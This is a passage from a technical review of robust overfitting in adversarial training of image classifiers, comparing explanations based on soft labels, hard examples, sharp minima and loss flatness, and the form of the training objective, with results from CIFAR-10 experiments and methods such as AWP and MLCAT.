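| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.20%, 15.40% | 17.86%, 17.18% | 18.29%, 18.39% |

The calibrated labels nearly eliminate the decline, and their settings are derived from a principle rather than tuned to minimise the decline. This result is some of the best evidence for the label explanation.

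It is less clear why the teacher's answers should be close to the true probabilities, since the teacher itself learned from one-hot labels. Dong, Liu and Shang prove a bound on the error, measured as total variation distance, but the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, unless many training images lie close together. Lee and Chung found that a teacher saved at its most robust epoch reduces the student's overfitting, while the same network saved at the end of training makes it worse. Self-distillation from the best checkpoint therefore still relies on early stopping, applied to the teacher's training instead of the student's.

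### Hard examples or small losses

Researchers who agree that memorisation is to blame still disagree about which examples are responsible. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, ranked images by the share of epochs in which the network classified them correctly under attack. They call the lowest-ranked images low-quality, and many of these look ambiguous even to people. They then split the CIFAR-10 training set into higher-ranked and lower-ranked halves of equal size, with balanced classes. Adversarial training on the higher-ranked half showed almost no robust overfitting, while training on the lower-ranked half showed far more.

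They also removed the worst images step by step. Robust overfitting ended once they had removed about 30% of CIFAR-10 for PGD training and about 50% for TRADES. It usually persisted when they removed the same number of images at random. With early stopping, removing the worst 40% of CIFAR-10 or 60% of CIFAR-100 reduced the robust accuracy of PGD training by less than one point.

Robust overfitting disappeared when the training set became smaller, so the simplest version of the data explanation, in which only the number of images matters, cannot be right.

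Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, reached a similar conclusion using a different measure of difficulty, each image's average robust loss over all epochs. They trained a ResNet-18 on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Robust overfitting did not occur with the easiest images, but it did with random ones and was more severe with the hardest. When they trained on the full set, the loss on the easiest tenth fell first. Late in training, the loss fell fastest on the hardest groups while robust test error rose.

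They also have a theory for linear classifiers. Each class is a mixture of groups of examples at different distances r from the boundary, where a smaller r means harder examples, and the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction. After training on examples at distance r, the robust error on new examples at distance r′ is

$$\Phi\left(r' g(r) - \varepsilon\right),$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, and g(r) measures how well the learned weights line up with the direction that separates the classes. Since g increases with r, easier training examples give better weights. For r′ = 3 and ε = 1, the robust error is about 4% if g is 0.9 and 31% if g is 0.5. The theorem compares training sets of the same size, so it does not imply that adding hard examples to a set of easy ones does harm. Indeed, Liu and colleagues found that hard examples improved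 robustness when they stopped training early.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, attribute robust overfitting to examples with a small loss instead. Training at small perturbation radii produces mostly small-loss examples and no robust overfitting, while training at 8/255 produces a mixture of small and large losses. They removed each kind in turn, based on each example's current loss. Removing small-loss examples prevented robust overfitting, but removing large-loss examples did not.

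| Study | Basis for ranking | Examples removed | Removed from | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong, Liu and Shang | Share of epochs correct under attack | Lowest 30% | Before training | Disappears |
| Liu and colleagues | Average loss over training | All but the 10,000 easiest | Before training | Does not occur |
| Yu and colleagues | Current loss | Small-loss | Start of training | Disappears |
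| Yu and colleagues | Current loss | Large-loss | Around epoch 100 | Remains |

Both findings can hold, because an image can be hard on average and still have a small loss at the end of training. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the overfitting to examples whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. A hard image that the network memorises at that point would belong to this group. The timing fits well, but nobody in these papers checked whether the hard images and the examples in this group are the same.

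Yu and colleagues also define a "small" loss broadly. Their threshold for CIFAR-10 is 1.5, which includes every attacked image whose correct class gets a probability above 22%. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that in normal adversarial training, more than 40% of the training images have a loss under 0.5 after the first learning-rate drop.

Removing an example as soon as its loss is small works like early stopping for that example, because fitting it further no longer lowers the training loss. This could prevent memorisation whichever examples are at fault, so the experiment is stronger evidence that excessive fitting is the problem than it is about which examples cause it. The large-loss experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that memorising hard examples causes the overfitting. But by epoch 100 the network may already have partly fitted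 some hard images, which would then escape removal. The experiment also starts removing examples later than the small-loss experiment does, so the two are not perfectly comparable.

### A minimum loss

Discarding small-loss examples shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues keep them and raise their loss. Their method, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), attacks each batch as usual and leaves losses of at least 1.5 unchanged. One version multiplies each smaller loss by the factor that raises it to 1.5, and holds that factor fixed when computing the gradient. An example with a loss of 0.1 then has 15 times its usual effect on the weights. The other version moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the total loss of the small-loss examples, then computes their loss at the new weights.

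| Method, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | PGD accuracy, best and final | AutoAttack accuracy, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.29%, 44.43% | 47.99%, 42.08% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90%, 56.87% | 28.12%, 26.93% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48%, 57.65% | 50.70%, 50.32% |

Despite its name, the method does not impose a strict constraint, because the weight perturbation may leave some examples below the threshold. It works against AutoAttack, whereas loss scaling seems to work under PGD but leaves the network much weaker against AutoAttack than ordinary adversarial training does. Yu and colleagues expected this weakness and included loss scaling only to test their explanation, but PGD accuracy that doesn't reflect real robustness is weak evidence for that explanation.

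Other attempts to reweight examples have had similar trouble. One earlier method gives extra weight to images that are misclassified after few PGD steps, which are mostly hard ones, but Liu and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later defeated it. Their own method gives hard images less weight. Adding it to a fast form of adversarial training raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 44.48% to 46.15%. Softer labels, based on a running average of predictions on attacked images, raised it to 51.17%. Changing the labels of hard examples evidently helps more than reducing their weight.

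### Clean images and over-memorisation

A small-loss example consists of a clean image and a perturbation, and either could cause robust overfitting. In *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried to find out which one does by training two networks differently from epoch 100. Robust overfitting largely disappeared in the network trained without the small-loss examples, but stayed severe in the one that kept them with their perturbations removed. They conclude that robust overfitting originates in the clean images.

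The experiment does not quite isolate the effect of the clean images. A network that trains on a large share of its images without attacks may lose some robustness for that reason alone. The paper's results with different attack strengths fit this explanation. With no perturbation on small-loss examples, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 45.17% to 36.61%, a larger drop than the 6.3 points with the usual perturbation of 8/255.

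Yu, Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to "non-effective features", which are robust on the training images but not on test images. The network learns more of them as its performance on the training set pulls ahead of its performance on the test set. This describes robust overfitting well, but it is hard to test as a cause because such features can be identified only by their failure to generalise. Yu, Shi and colleagues propose attacking small-loss examples more strongly, and they report almost no robust overfitting at an attack strength of 16/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack still fell from 49.11% to 46.24%, and final clean accuracy was 76.84%, compared with 83.87% at the usual strength.

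Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, also concentrate on clean images, but seek one explanation for overfitting in ordinary training, multi-step adversarial training and single-step adversarial training. In all three, they observe that networks suddenly become very confident about certain training examples and stay that way. When this happens with an attacked image, the network is usually very confident about the clean version too. To reduce overfitting, they therefore identify high-confidence clean images and either remove them or alter them with augmentation.

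Single-step collapse and robust overfitting may have different causes even though they share a symptom, because only single-step collapse also destroys robustness on the training images. Preventing extreme confidence could therefore help with each for a different reason.

### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues suggest that a network that fits one-hot labels too closely loses features shared by several classes, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. Wheels don't help the network distinguish an automobile from a truck, but they do help it rule out the other eight classes in CIFAR-10, which are mostly animals.

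Early in training, both shared and class-specific features lower the robust loss. Suppose the only classes are automobile, truck and frog, and a wheel adds equally to the first two logits. However much it adds, the loss on an automobile cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69, because truck stays equally likely. To lower the loss further, the network needs features found only on automobiles. Wei and colleagues argue that it also stops using the shared features, because once the rest of the loss is small, raising the truck logit for an automobile increases the loss. A softer label that leaves some probability for truck removes much of that increase.

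A network's reliance on features shared between classes can be measured from each feature's contribution to a class's logit, which is the feature's value multiplied by its weight for that class. Averaging these contributions over attacked test images of each class gives one vector per class, and the measure is the sum of the positive cosines between pairs of these vectors. In adversarial training with one-hot labels, this sum rose until the most robust checkpoint and was much lower at the end of training. With distillation, it differed little between the most robust and final checkpoints.

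The measurements fit the account but don't establish the direction of cause, because memorising individual images could reduce both robustness and the use of shared features. The account adds to the label-noise argument by giving a reason why the soft label should favour particular wrong classes, which uniform label smoothing does not do.

### Why robust teachers can fail

A more robust teacher often doesn't produce a better student, and sometimes it makes the student's overfitting worse. This is hard to explain if soft labels help because they are closer to the truth. Lee and Chung connect these failures to the hard examples.

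They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods and ten random seeds, and evaluated each at its most robust epoch. They call a training image robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 of its networks misclassify the image under attack. Of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 8,979 were robustly unlearnable for MobileNet-V2, a small network, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a Wide ResNet with 34 layers. Larger networks can learn many of the images that smaller ones cannot, so bad labels do not fully explain why these images are hard to learn.

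In Lee and Chung's theory, the student is a two-layer network that cannot represent the feature that identifies an unlearnable image. Let s be the probability that the student gives the correct class, and p the probability that the teacher gives it. The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's output is

$$s - p.$$

A student that cannot detect the feature starts with an output near s = 0.5. If the teacher's output p is the same, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If the teacher can detect the feature and outputs p = 0.98, the gradient is −0.48. Training then pushes the student to raise its output, which it can do only by fitting the random noise in that particular image. Lee and Chung prove that this memorised noise eventually outweighs the useful signal. A one-hot label has the same effect because it is equivalent to a teacher with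 p = 1 on every image.

This suggests choosing a teacher by its uncertainty on the images the student can't learn, and Lee and Chung report that this uncertainty is a strong indicator of the student's robustness. It also explains how a teacher can be too good for a small student, since a calibrated soft label that is accurate for the image can still be wrong for a student that can't learn it.

The theory allows at most on the order of log d unlearnable examples, where log d is about 8 for a CIFAR-10 image, but ResNet-18 had thousands in the experiments. The number of unlearnable examples also poorly predicts how much a network overfits. The 34-layer Wide ResNet has less than a third as many as ResNet-18, but in the experiments of Yu and colleagues its AutoAttack accuracy fell by 6.0 points late in training, compared with 5.9 for ResNet-18. Larger networks may have fewer such images to memorise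 but memorise them more easily.

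## The explanation from sharp minima and late training

Robust error often starts to rise just after the learning rate drops, which neither a shortage of data nor overconfident labels explains. A third explanation is that the drop lets training settle at a sharp minimum, where the robust loss is very low on the training images but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. While the learning rate is high, each update moves the weights too far for them to stay in such a minimum. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

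Sharpness could harm robustness on new images because the loss on those images has its minimum at slightly different weights than the training loss. Suppose the two loss curves have the same shape, but the one for new images is shifted by 0.1 along one weight. Near the minimum, the loss grows as h/2 times the squared distance, where h is the curvature. The shift therefore raises the loss on new images by 0.005h, which is 0.01 for a curvature of 2 and 1 for a curvature of 200.

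### Flatness and the scale of the weights

A common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. It gives the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most. But it also depends on the size of the weights, which can change without changing what the network computes. For example, a network with weights a and b might output abx and have loss (ab − 1)². The weights a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same output for every input, but the largest eigenvalue is 4 in the first case and about 200 in the second.

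*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports the same problem in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Scaling the network's weights up lowered the largest eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and scaling them down raised it to 7,936. Neither change affected the network's robustness.

The solution is to limit the change in each layer's weights to a fixed fraction of their size. In the small example, increasing a by 1% raises the loss from 0 to 0.0001 whether a is 1 or 10.

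### Adversarial weight perturbation

If sharp minima cause robust overfitting, training should penalise them. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), from Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, does this by attacking the weights as well as the images. Write ρ(w) for the average robust loss at weights w. Adding the sharpness ρ(w + v) − ρ(w) to ρ(w) leaves just ρ(w + v), so the problem becomes

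$$\min_w \max_{v} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_{w+v}(x_i + \delta_i), y_i), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\| \text{ for every layer } l.$$

Each image has its own perturbation δ, but all images share the same v. For each batch, training goes through these steps:

1. Attack the images with ten PGD steps at the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient g of the average loss on the attacked images with respect to the weights.
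3. Move each layer's weights in the direction that raises this loss, by v = γ‖w‖ g/‖g‖, with the norms taken within the layer.
4. Compute the gradient again at the perturbed weights, on the same attacked images, and take an ordinary training step with it.
5. Subtract v, so that the weights return to where they were apart from the training step.

More rounds of attacking images and weights helped very little. One round adds about 8% to the training time.

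Wu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on three datasets and tested it with 20 PGD steps. The γ in these runs was 0.01, except that the best CIFAR-10 figure for AWP under the max norm comes from a comparison with γ = 0.005:

| Dataset and norm | Adversarial training, best and final | With AWP, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max norm | 52.79%, 44.44% | 55.39%, 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100, max norm | 27.22%, 20.82% | 30.71%, 30.28% |
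| SVHN, max norm | 53.36%, 44.49% | 59.12%, 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 69.15%, 65.93% | 72.69%, 72.08% |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 41.33%, 35.27% | 45.60%, 44.66% |
| SVHN, L2 | 66.87%, 65.03% | 72.57%, 67.73% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, AWP removes nearly all of the late decline and also improves the best checkpoint, which none of the weight penalties or simple augmentations in the 2020 experiments clearly did. AWP was less successful on SVHN, where the decline under L2 attacks grew from 1.8 to 4.8 points, although the final network was still more robust than without AWP.

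AWP also improves accuracy under AutoAttack, though the gain depends on the training method. For the best checkpoints of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, AWP raised accuracy from 52.60% to 54.04% with plain PGD training and from 53.08% to 56.17% with TRADES. With 500,000 extra pseudo-labelled images, the gain was only about half a point, from 59.53% to 60.05%, which suggests that AWP and extra data partly fix the same problem.

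The direction of the weight perturbation matters. Random perturbations flattened the loss only when they were at least 60% as long as the weights, and at that size the network could no longer fit its training images well. AWP can also perturb the weights too much. At γ = 0.02, the loss was flatter than at any smaller γ and the robust generalisation gap was at its smallest, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images.

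Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical justification, based on a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound limits the average error of networks whose weights vary randomly around the trained ones. If each weight varies with standard deviation σ, the robust error on new data is at most the robust training error, plus the average increase caused by the random variation, plus

$$4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)},$$

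where δ is the probability that the bound fails. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if this term is below 1. For 50,000 images that requires σ to be more than about 1.3% of ‖w‖. But σ applies to each of a ResNet-18's 11 million or so weights, so the whole perturbation would be about 40 times as long as the weight vector itself. AWP's perturbations are at most 1% as long. The bound may have inspired the method, but it can't explain why the method works.

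### Weight averaging

A cheaper way to look for flat minima is to average the weights over time. Late in training, the weights tend to bounce between the walls of a valley, and their average lies nearer the middle. Stochastic weight averaging saves the weights at intervals late in training and uses the plain average as the final network. Robust training often uses a moving average instead. After each update to the weights θ, the average φ becomes

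$$\varphi \leftarrow a\varphi + (1-a)\theta,$$

with a slightly below 1. The average plays no part in training unless someone adds a term to the loss that uses it.

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues tested a moving average of the weights on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.51% to 49.89% at the best checkpoint and from 42.31% to 43.83% at the end of training. The late decline in accuracy grew slightly, from 5.2 to 6.1 points. This is unsurprising because the average depends mostly on recent weights. With a = 0.999, half of it comes from the latest 700 updates, which is less than two epochs at the usual batch size of 128. Averaging combined with distillation again nearly removed the decline, so most of that effect must come from the distillation or from the combination.

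### How flatness changes during overfitting

Wu and colleagues had judged flatness from plots of the robust loss along random directions. In their main run the surface stayed flat until the most robust epoch, the 103rd, and then became steadily sharper. Stutz and colleagues found such plots hard to judge and defined two numerical measures. With R(w) for the robust loss on test images, they are

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\left[R(w+\nu)\right] - R(w) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{\nu} R(w+\nu) - R(w).$$

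Both measures add a perturbation ν to the weights and rerun the attack on the images against the perturbed weights. In each layer, the norm of ν is at most ξ times the norm of the weights. The average-case measure uses ten random perturbations with ξ = 0.5. The worst-case measure searches for the most damaging perturbation and uses ξ = 0.00075, because a much smaller change can raise the loss when its direction is chosen to do so. A lower value of either measure means a flatter loss.

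They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with many variations of adversarial training, including different losses, optimisers, activation functions and augmentation. For the plain version, the best epoch was the 60th, when the learning rate first drops. From then on the robust test loss rose, and both measures rose with it. Early stopping therefore picks a flatter network. These are some of the networks at the end of training, with robust test error under AutoAttack:

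| Training method | Robust test error | Robust training error | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 8.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Weight averaging | 60.0% | 10.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| SiLU activation function | 60.0% | 5.6% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
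| AWP | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| AutoAugment | 54.0% | 47.9% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Additional unlabelled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 |

Across all the models tested, average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust test loss. Worst-case sharpness, which is closer to what AWP minimises, had a correlation of only 0.54.

The table also has some awkward rows. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat minima, gave the lowest average-case sharpness but a robust error of 58.6%. Label smoothing halved the average-case sharpness and barely changed robust error. Weight averaging is supposed to help by finding flatter minima, but here it lowered the error by 2.8 points while average-case sharpness rose slightly. (The errors come from 1,000 test images, so differences of two or three points may be noise.)

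The correlation of 0.85 is also with robust loss, not robust error. By the end of plain adversarial training, the robust test loss was around 4, well above the 2.3 that a network would get by giving all ten classes equal probability. Stutz and colleagues found that lowering the loss from such high values mostly makes wrong answers less confident and corrects few of them.

### Cause or symptom

Flatness and robustness could go together because sharp minima transfer poorly, or because fitting the training images too closely causes both sharpness and poor robustness. The training errors in the table fit the second explanation rather well. The networks trained with AWP, AutoAugment and unlabelled images still misclassified more than 40% of attacked training images, compared with 10.7% for plain adversarial training. So AWP may work by making close fitting harder, with flatness as a side effect.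 The results of Yu and colleagues also support this explanation, since perturbing the weights only to raise the loss on well-fitted examples was enough to remove most of the decline.

AWP is still better evidence than a correlation, because it is designed to change sharpness and robust overfitting nearly disappears when it is used. But no experiment in these papers changes sharpness while holding the robust training loss fixed.

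The largest test of the correlation came out against flatness. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with different architectures, losses, batch sizes and amounts of data, and ranked them by robust generalisation gap and by various measures computed on the training images. A positive Kendall rank coefficient means that higher values of the measure tend to go with larger gaps:

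| Measure | Rank coefficient |
|---|---|
| Estimated sharpness, clean images | −0.07 |
| Estimated sharpness, attacked images | −0.22 |
| Average-case flatness measure | −0.36 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness measure, attacked images | 0.59 |
| Cross-entropy loss on attacked images | −0.78 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that flatness measures generally predict the gap poorly, with the PAC-Bayes measure a clear exception, and that sharper minima can even go with smaller gaps. The robust training loss predicts the gap better than any of the flatness measures. A lower loss goes with a larger gap, as one would expect if close fitting is the underlying problem.

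This doesn't directly contradict Stutz and colleagues, who correlated flatness mostly with the robust test loss. A network can have a small gap because it does badly on both the training and test sets. Kim and colleagues' collection includes networks trained without any attack, which have almost no robustness on either set and so almost no gap, however sharp their minima are. Wu and colleagues had already found a milder case. Of the methods they compared, early stopping gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap but not the highest robust accuracy, because when training stopped early the network classified only about 60% of attacked training images correctly, compared with 84% at the end of full training.

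The choice of measure can even reverse the correlation between sharpness and generalisation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) compares networks trained on ImageNet. For one average-case measure, the rank correlation with generalisation was 0.46 with logit normalisation and −0.55 without it. The scale of the logits largely determines how confident a network is, so removing the effect of layer-by-layer rescaling does not make a sharpness measure independent of confidence.

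Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, make the role of confidence explicit. For the last layer, with weights w, inputs φ and predicted probabilities p, they derive the sharpness at a single image as

$$\|w\|^2 \, \|\varphi\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1 - p_j).$$

Multiplying φ by ten and dividing w by ten leaves this unchanged, but confidence changes it a lot. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when both have probability 0.5 and about 0.02 when one has probability 0.99. The label does not appear in the formula, so a confidently wrong answer also counts as flat. Walter and colleagues observed that attacks often move images from sharp regions into flat ones where the network is confidently wrong. They prove that flatness at an image protects a neighbourhood around it, but that neighbourhood may be smaller than the perturbation set.

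### An imbalance between training and attack

Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the timing to an imbalance between the optimiser and the attack, and don't treat sharpness as the basic cause. They describe adversarial training as a game in which the optimiser lowers the loss and the attack raises it. The two are balanced at a high learning rate, but a lower rate lets the optimiser fit finer details while the attack stays as strong as before.

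They first trained with a constant learning rate, which Rice and colleagues had not included in their tests of schedules, and robust test accuracy did not decline by the end of training. When they lowered the rate, accuracy declined afterward, whichever epoch they chose. Dividing the rate by larger factors, up to 20, made the decline worse. The long runs of Dong, Liu and Shang show that robust error can also rise at a fixed rate, so lowering the rate is not necessary for the decline. A constant high rate is still not much of a remedy, because the first reduction also brings the network to its most robust point.

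Their account of the damage involves non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the class but that an attack can reverse. Suppose an attack adds dog-like patterns to a training image of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog. After the learning rate drops, the network can memorise this image as a cat, and it then associates those dog-like patterns with cats. Test images of dogs contain similar patterns, so an attack can more easily make the network classify them as cats.

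To test part of this explanation, Wang, Li and colleagues collected adversarial training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. The later network classified most of them correctly if the learning rate had dropped, but fewer than 25% if it had not. The explanation also implies that cats mistaken for dogs in training should lead to more dogs mistaken for cats in testing. The correlation between the two kinds of mistake rose after the drop and stayed near zero in the run without one. This is fairly specific evidence for the explanation, because general overfitting gives no obvious reason for the mistakes to reverse direction.

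The results with different attack strengths are harder to interpret. The decline was largest at a radius of about 10/255. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the smaller decline at larger radii to an attack strong enough to restore the balance. But networks trained at large radii may just have less robustness to lose, which could also explain the similar results of Wei and colleagues.

Their remedy is ReBAT, whose final network is about as robust as its best checkpoint. It lowers the learning rate by a smaller factor and penalises differences between the current network's predictions and those of its moving average. But the penalty also gives the network soft labels, so ReBAT's success is equally compatible with the explanation from memorised labels.

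### A generalisation bound that follows training

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, connect the learning rate to sharpness mathematically. They model gradient descent with momentum, in which each update also includes a fraction κ of the previous one. Without momentum, a step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ in a direction with curvature λ, so the weights fly off if ηλ is above 2. With momentum, they stay near the minimum only if

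$$\lambda < \frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}.$$

With the usual momentum of κ = 0.9, the limit on sharpness is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Each tenfold drop in the learning rate therefore lets training enter regions ten times as sharp. This also fits the SVHN runs of Rice and colleagues, which started at a learning rate of 0.01, where the limit is already 380, and lost robust test accuracy before any drop.

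Because each batch gives a slightly different gradient, the weights never settle at one point. Xu and Zhang treat them as a random cloud Q with variance σᵢ² in the i-th direction of the Hessian, and derive a PAC-Bayes bound at each stage of training:

$$\text{robust loss on new data} \le \text{robust training loss} + \text{bias} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + C.$$

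The bias terms depend on how far the centre of the cloud lies from a reference point. P is a distribution of weights fixed before training, β is a positive constant, and C collects the remaining terms. The sum is large when the weights vary a lot in directions where the loss is sharp. Once the cloud has settled, each of its terms equals

$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\eta\, s_i}{(1-\kappa)\left(2 - \frac{\eta\lambda_i}{1+\kappa}\right)},$$

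where sᵢ is the variance of the gradient noise in that direction.

With λ = 20, s = 1 and κ = 0.9, the term is 1.06 at a learning rate of 0.1. It falls to 0.053 right after the rate drops to 0.01, because the cloud contracts. Xu and Zhang link this fall to the sudden improvement in robustness. As training continues at the lower rate, curvature and noise both grow. In their ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the largest curvatures rose by a factor of four between epochs 100 and 150, and the noise doubled. In the example, these increases raise the term from 0.053 to 0.127. Xu and Zhang link this slower rise to robust overfitting.

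Sharpness contributes less to the rise than their description suggests. Quadrupling the curvature alone raises the term to just 0.063, while doubling the noise alone raises it to 0.106. Curvature has the smaller effect because it also narrows the cloud in the same direction, which nearly cancels the direct increase unless λ is close to the stability limit. The formula assumes a settled cloud, whereas Xu and Zhang use a step-by-step version shortly after each drop, so the proportions in a real run may differ.

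The comparison with ordinary training supports their account. In ordinary training, the largest curvatures also grew after the first drop, but they fell almost to zero after the second. In adversarial training they kept growing. Xu and Zhang argue that this growth is unavoidable, and they prove that a sufficiently low robust training loss requires large curvature in some directions.

The analysis makes the strong assumptions that the cloud is Gaussian, that the loss is roughly quadratic around it, and that the gradient noise aligns with the Hessian's directions. The last was checked only for the directions of largest curvature. The analysis also estimates the terms in at most 20 directions out of millions and compares the resulting curves with robust test error by eye. The variance term rises as robust overfitting sets in, but the classifier is also memorising training images at that point,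 which could increase both curvature and gradient noise.

In their measurements, AWP kept the curvature and the noise from growing, but the robust training loss stayed high and the bias terms gradually drifted. They take this as a sign that AWP penalises sharpness too heavily, including in directions needed for robust features, and they propose a version that penalises only some directions.

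## The explanation from the form of the objective

A fourth explanation is the form of the training objective. Robey and colleagues point out that when a loss adds a clean term and a robust term with a fixed weight, standard learning theory bounds how much the sum can change between training data and new data, but not how much each term can. Suppose the clean loss on the training images is 0.4, the robust loss is 1.4 and the weight is 1, so the sum is 1.8. Even if theory guarantees the same sum on new images, the clean loss there could be 0.1 and the robust loss 1.7.

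The argument does not explain robust overfitting in plain PGD training, where the loss has only one term and a guarantee for that loss would be a guarantee for robustness. It does seem to fit the late stage of adversarial training, when robust test error rises while clean test error falls slightly. Robey and colleagues aimed the argument mostly at the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. A later paper by some of the same researchers directly attributes robust overfitting to the loss that the attacker maximises.

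### A limit on the clean loss

Robey and colleagues replace the weighted sum with a constrained problem. With $L_{\text{rob}}$ for the average robust loss, $L_{\text{clean}}$ for the average clean loss and ρ for the highest clean loss they will accept, it is

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{rob}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) \le \rho.$$

The limit applies to the clean loss. The formulation therefore promises a level of clean performance, but for robustness it promises only the best that this level allows. To solve the problem, they introduce a dual variable ν and form the Lagrangian

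$$\mathcal{L}(\theta, \nu) = L_{\text{rob}}(\theta) + \nu\left(L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) - \rho\right), \qquad \nu \ge 0.$$

If a network meets the limit, the second term is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is largest at ν = 0, where it equals the robust loss. If the network breaks the limit, the Lagrangian grows without bound as ν increases. Choosing θ to minimise the Lagrangian's largest value over ν is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

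Training has to work in the opposite order. It lowers the Lagrangian for the current ν and then adjusts ν, which corresponds to

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0} \min_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta, \nu).$$

The optimal value of this dual problem cannot exceed that of the constrained problem, because for every ν the Lagrangian at the constrained solution is no higher than the robust loss there. The dual value can be lower, and the difference is called the duality gap.

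### Three candidate models

A small example shows how the gap arises. Suppose training could produce only three models, and the clean loss may be at most 0.8:

| Model | Clean loss | Robust loss | Robust + 0.5 × clean | Robust + 1 × clean | Robust + 2 × clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.60 | 2.20 | 3.40 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.05 | 2.40 | 3.10 |
| C | 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.10 | 2.30 | 2.70 |

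(A's robust loss can be lower than its clean loss if the two use different formulas. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Robey and colleagues use cross-entropy for the clean loss and a Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in TRADES, for the robust loss.)

A breaks the limit, and B is more robust than C, so B is the best choice. But B has a lower weighted sum than A only if the weight on the clean loss is above 1.4, and a lower sum than C only if the weight is below 0.67. No weight meets both conditions, so minimizing the sum never selects B at any fixed weight. The sum is lowest for A at weights below 1.125 and for C at weights above that.

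Adjusting the weight ν during training does not produce B. While ν is below 1.125, training produces A, whose clean loss is 0.4 above the limit, so ν rises. Above 1.125, training produces C, whose clean loss is below the limit, so ν falls again. Training therefore alternates between A and C. At ν = 1.125, both have a Lagrangian of 1.45, which is the optimal value of the dual problem and 0.25 below B's robust loss of 1.7.

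The figure of 1.45 is the average robust loss from using A for a random half of the images and C for the rest, which would give an average clean loss of 0.8. Robey and colleagues assume that the class of networks is rich enough for a single network to do about as well. For any two networks and any weighted average of their outputs, some network in the class must come within α of that average on every input. If the loss is also convex in the outputs, averaging the outputs of A and C equally gives a clean loss of at most 0.8 and a robust loss of at most 1.45, which beats B.

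They state that the duality gap is then at most Mα, where M limits how fast the loss changes with the outputs. Their proof appears to drop a term that depends on the dual variable, so (1 + ν)Mα is a safer bound, where ν comes from a slightly stricter version of the problem. The gap still vanishes as α approaches zero, but α may not be small for real networks. A wide enough network can contain both A and C and average their outputs, but a ResNet-18 has a fixed size.

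Another solution is to change the Lagrangian. An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic term that grows with the violation of the limit. With v for the clean loss minus ρ, and c for a fixed positive number, it is

$$L_{\text{rob}} + \frac{1}{2c}\left(\max(0,\ \nu + cv)^2 - \nu^2\right).$$

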